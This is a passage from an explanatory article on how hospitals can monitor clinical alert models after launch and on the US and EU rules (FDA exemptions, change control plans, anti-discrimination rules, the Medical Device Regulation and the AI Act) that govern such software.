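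Either drift or successful treatment could lower the positive predictive value, so monitoring has to include what staff did after each alert and what happened to patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest tracking outcomes in important patient groups, but warn that this has the same weaknesses as any before-and-after comparison. They consider the best test to be a cluster-randomised trial in which only some caregivers, chosen at random, have access to the model.

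A hospital that introduces alerts ward by ward can randomise the order with little extra effort, and compare wards that have the alerts with those still waiting. Each year after the launch, it can again compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below. If those above no longer do better, the alert may have stopped helping or staff may have stopped responding to it.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

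In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some alert software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets several conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation. In 2022, FDA guidance said that software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm does not qualify for the exemption. The agency relaxed parts of that guidance in January 2026, but the law still requires that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation. A nurse with minutes to act can hardly review how a neural network reached its score. In 2024, the FDA cleared eCART, the ward risk score described earlier.

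A developer can also ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which sets out how the developer will update and test the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues object that the monitoring the FDA describes focuses on predictive performance. In the radiotherapy example, a plan that allowed retraining whenever calibration worsened would have permitted the update that made the harm permanent.

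Since May 2025, American hospitals that receive federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule focuses on a model's inputs, so it may miss a model that doesn't use race but still makes more errors for Black patients, as in the MIMIC-III audit.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. It puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do, and requires an independent body to assess the software before sale. A sepsis alert could fall into one of the highest classes, because a missed case can be fatal. Manufacturers must provide clinical evidence and keep collecting data on safety and performance after launch.

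The EU's AI Act will add requirements for medical devices that use AI and need this independent assessment. The requirements cover the quality of training data, automatic logs, human oversight and monitoring after sale. The original start date for these devices was August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it by up to a year.
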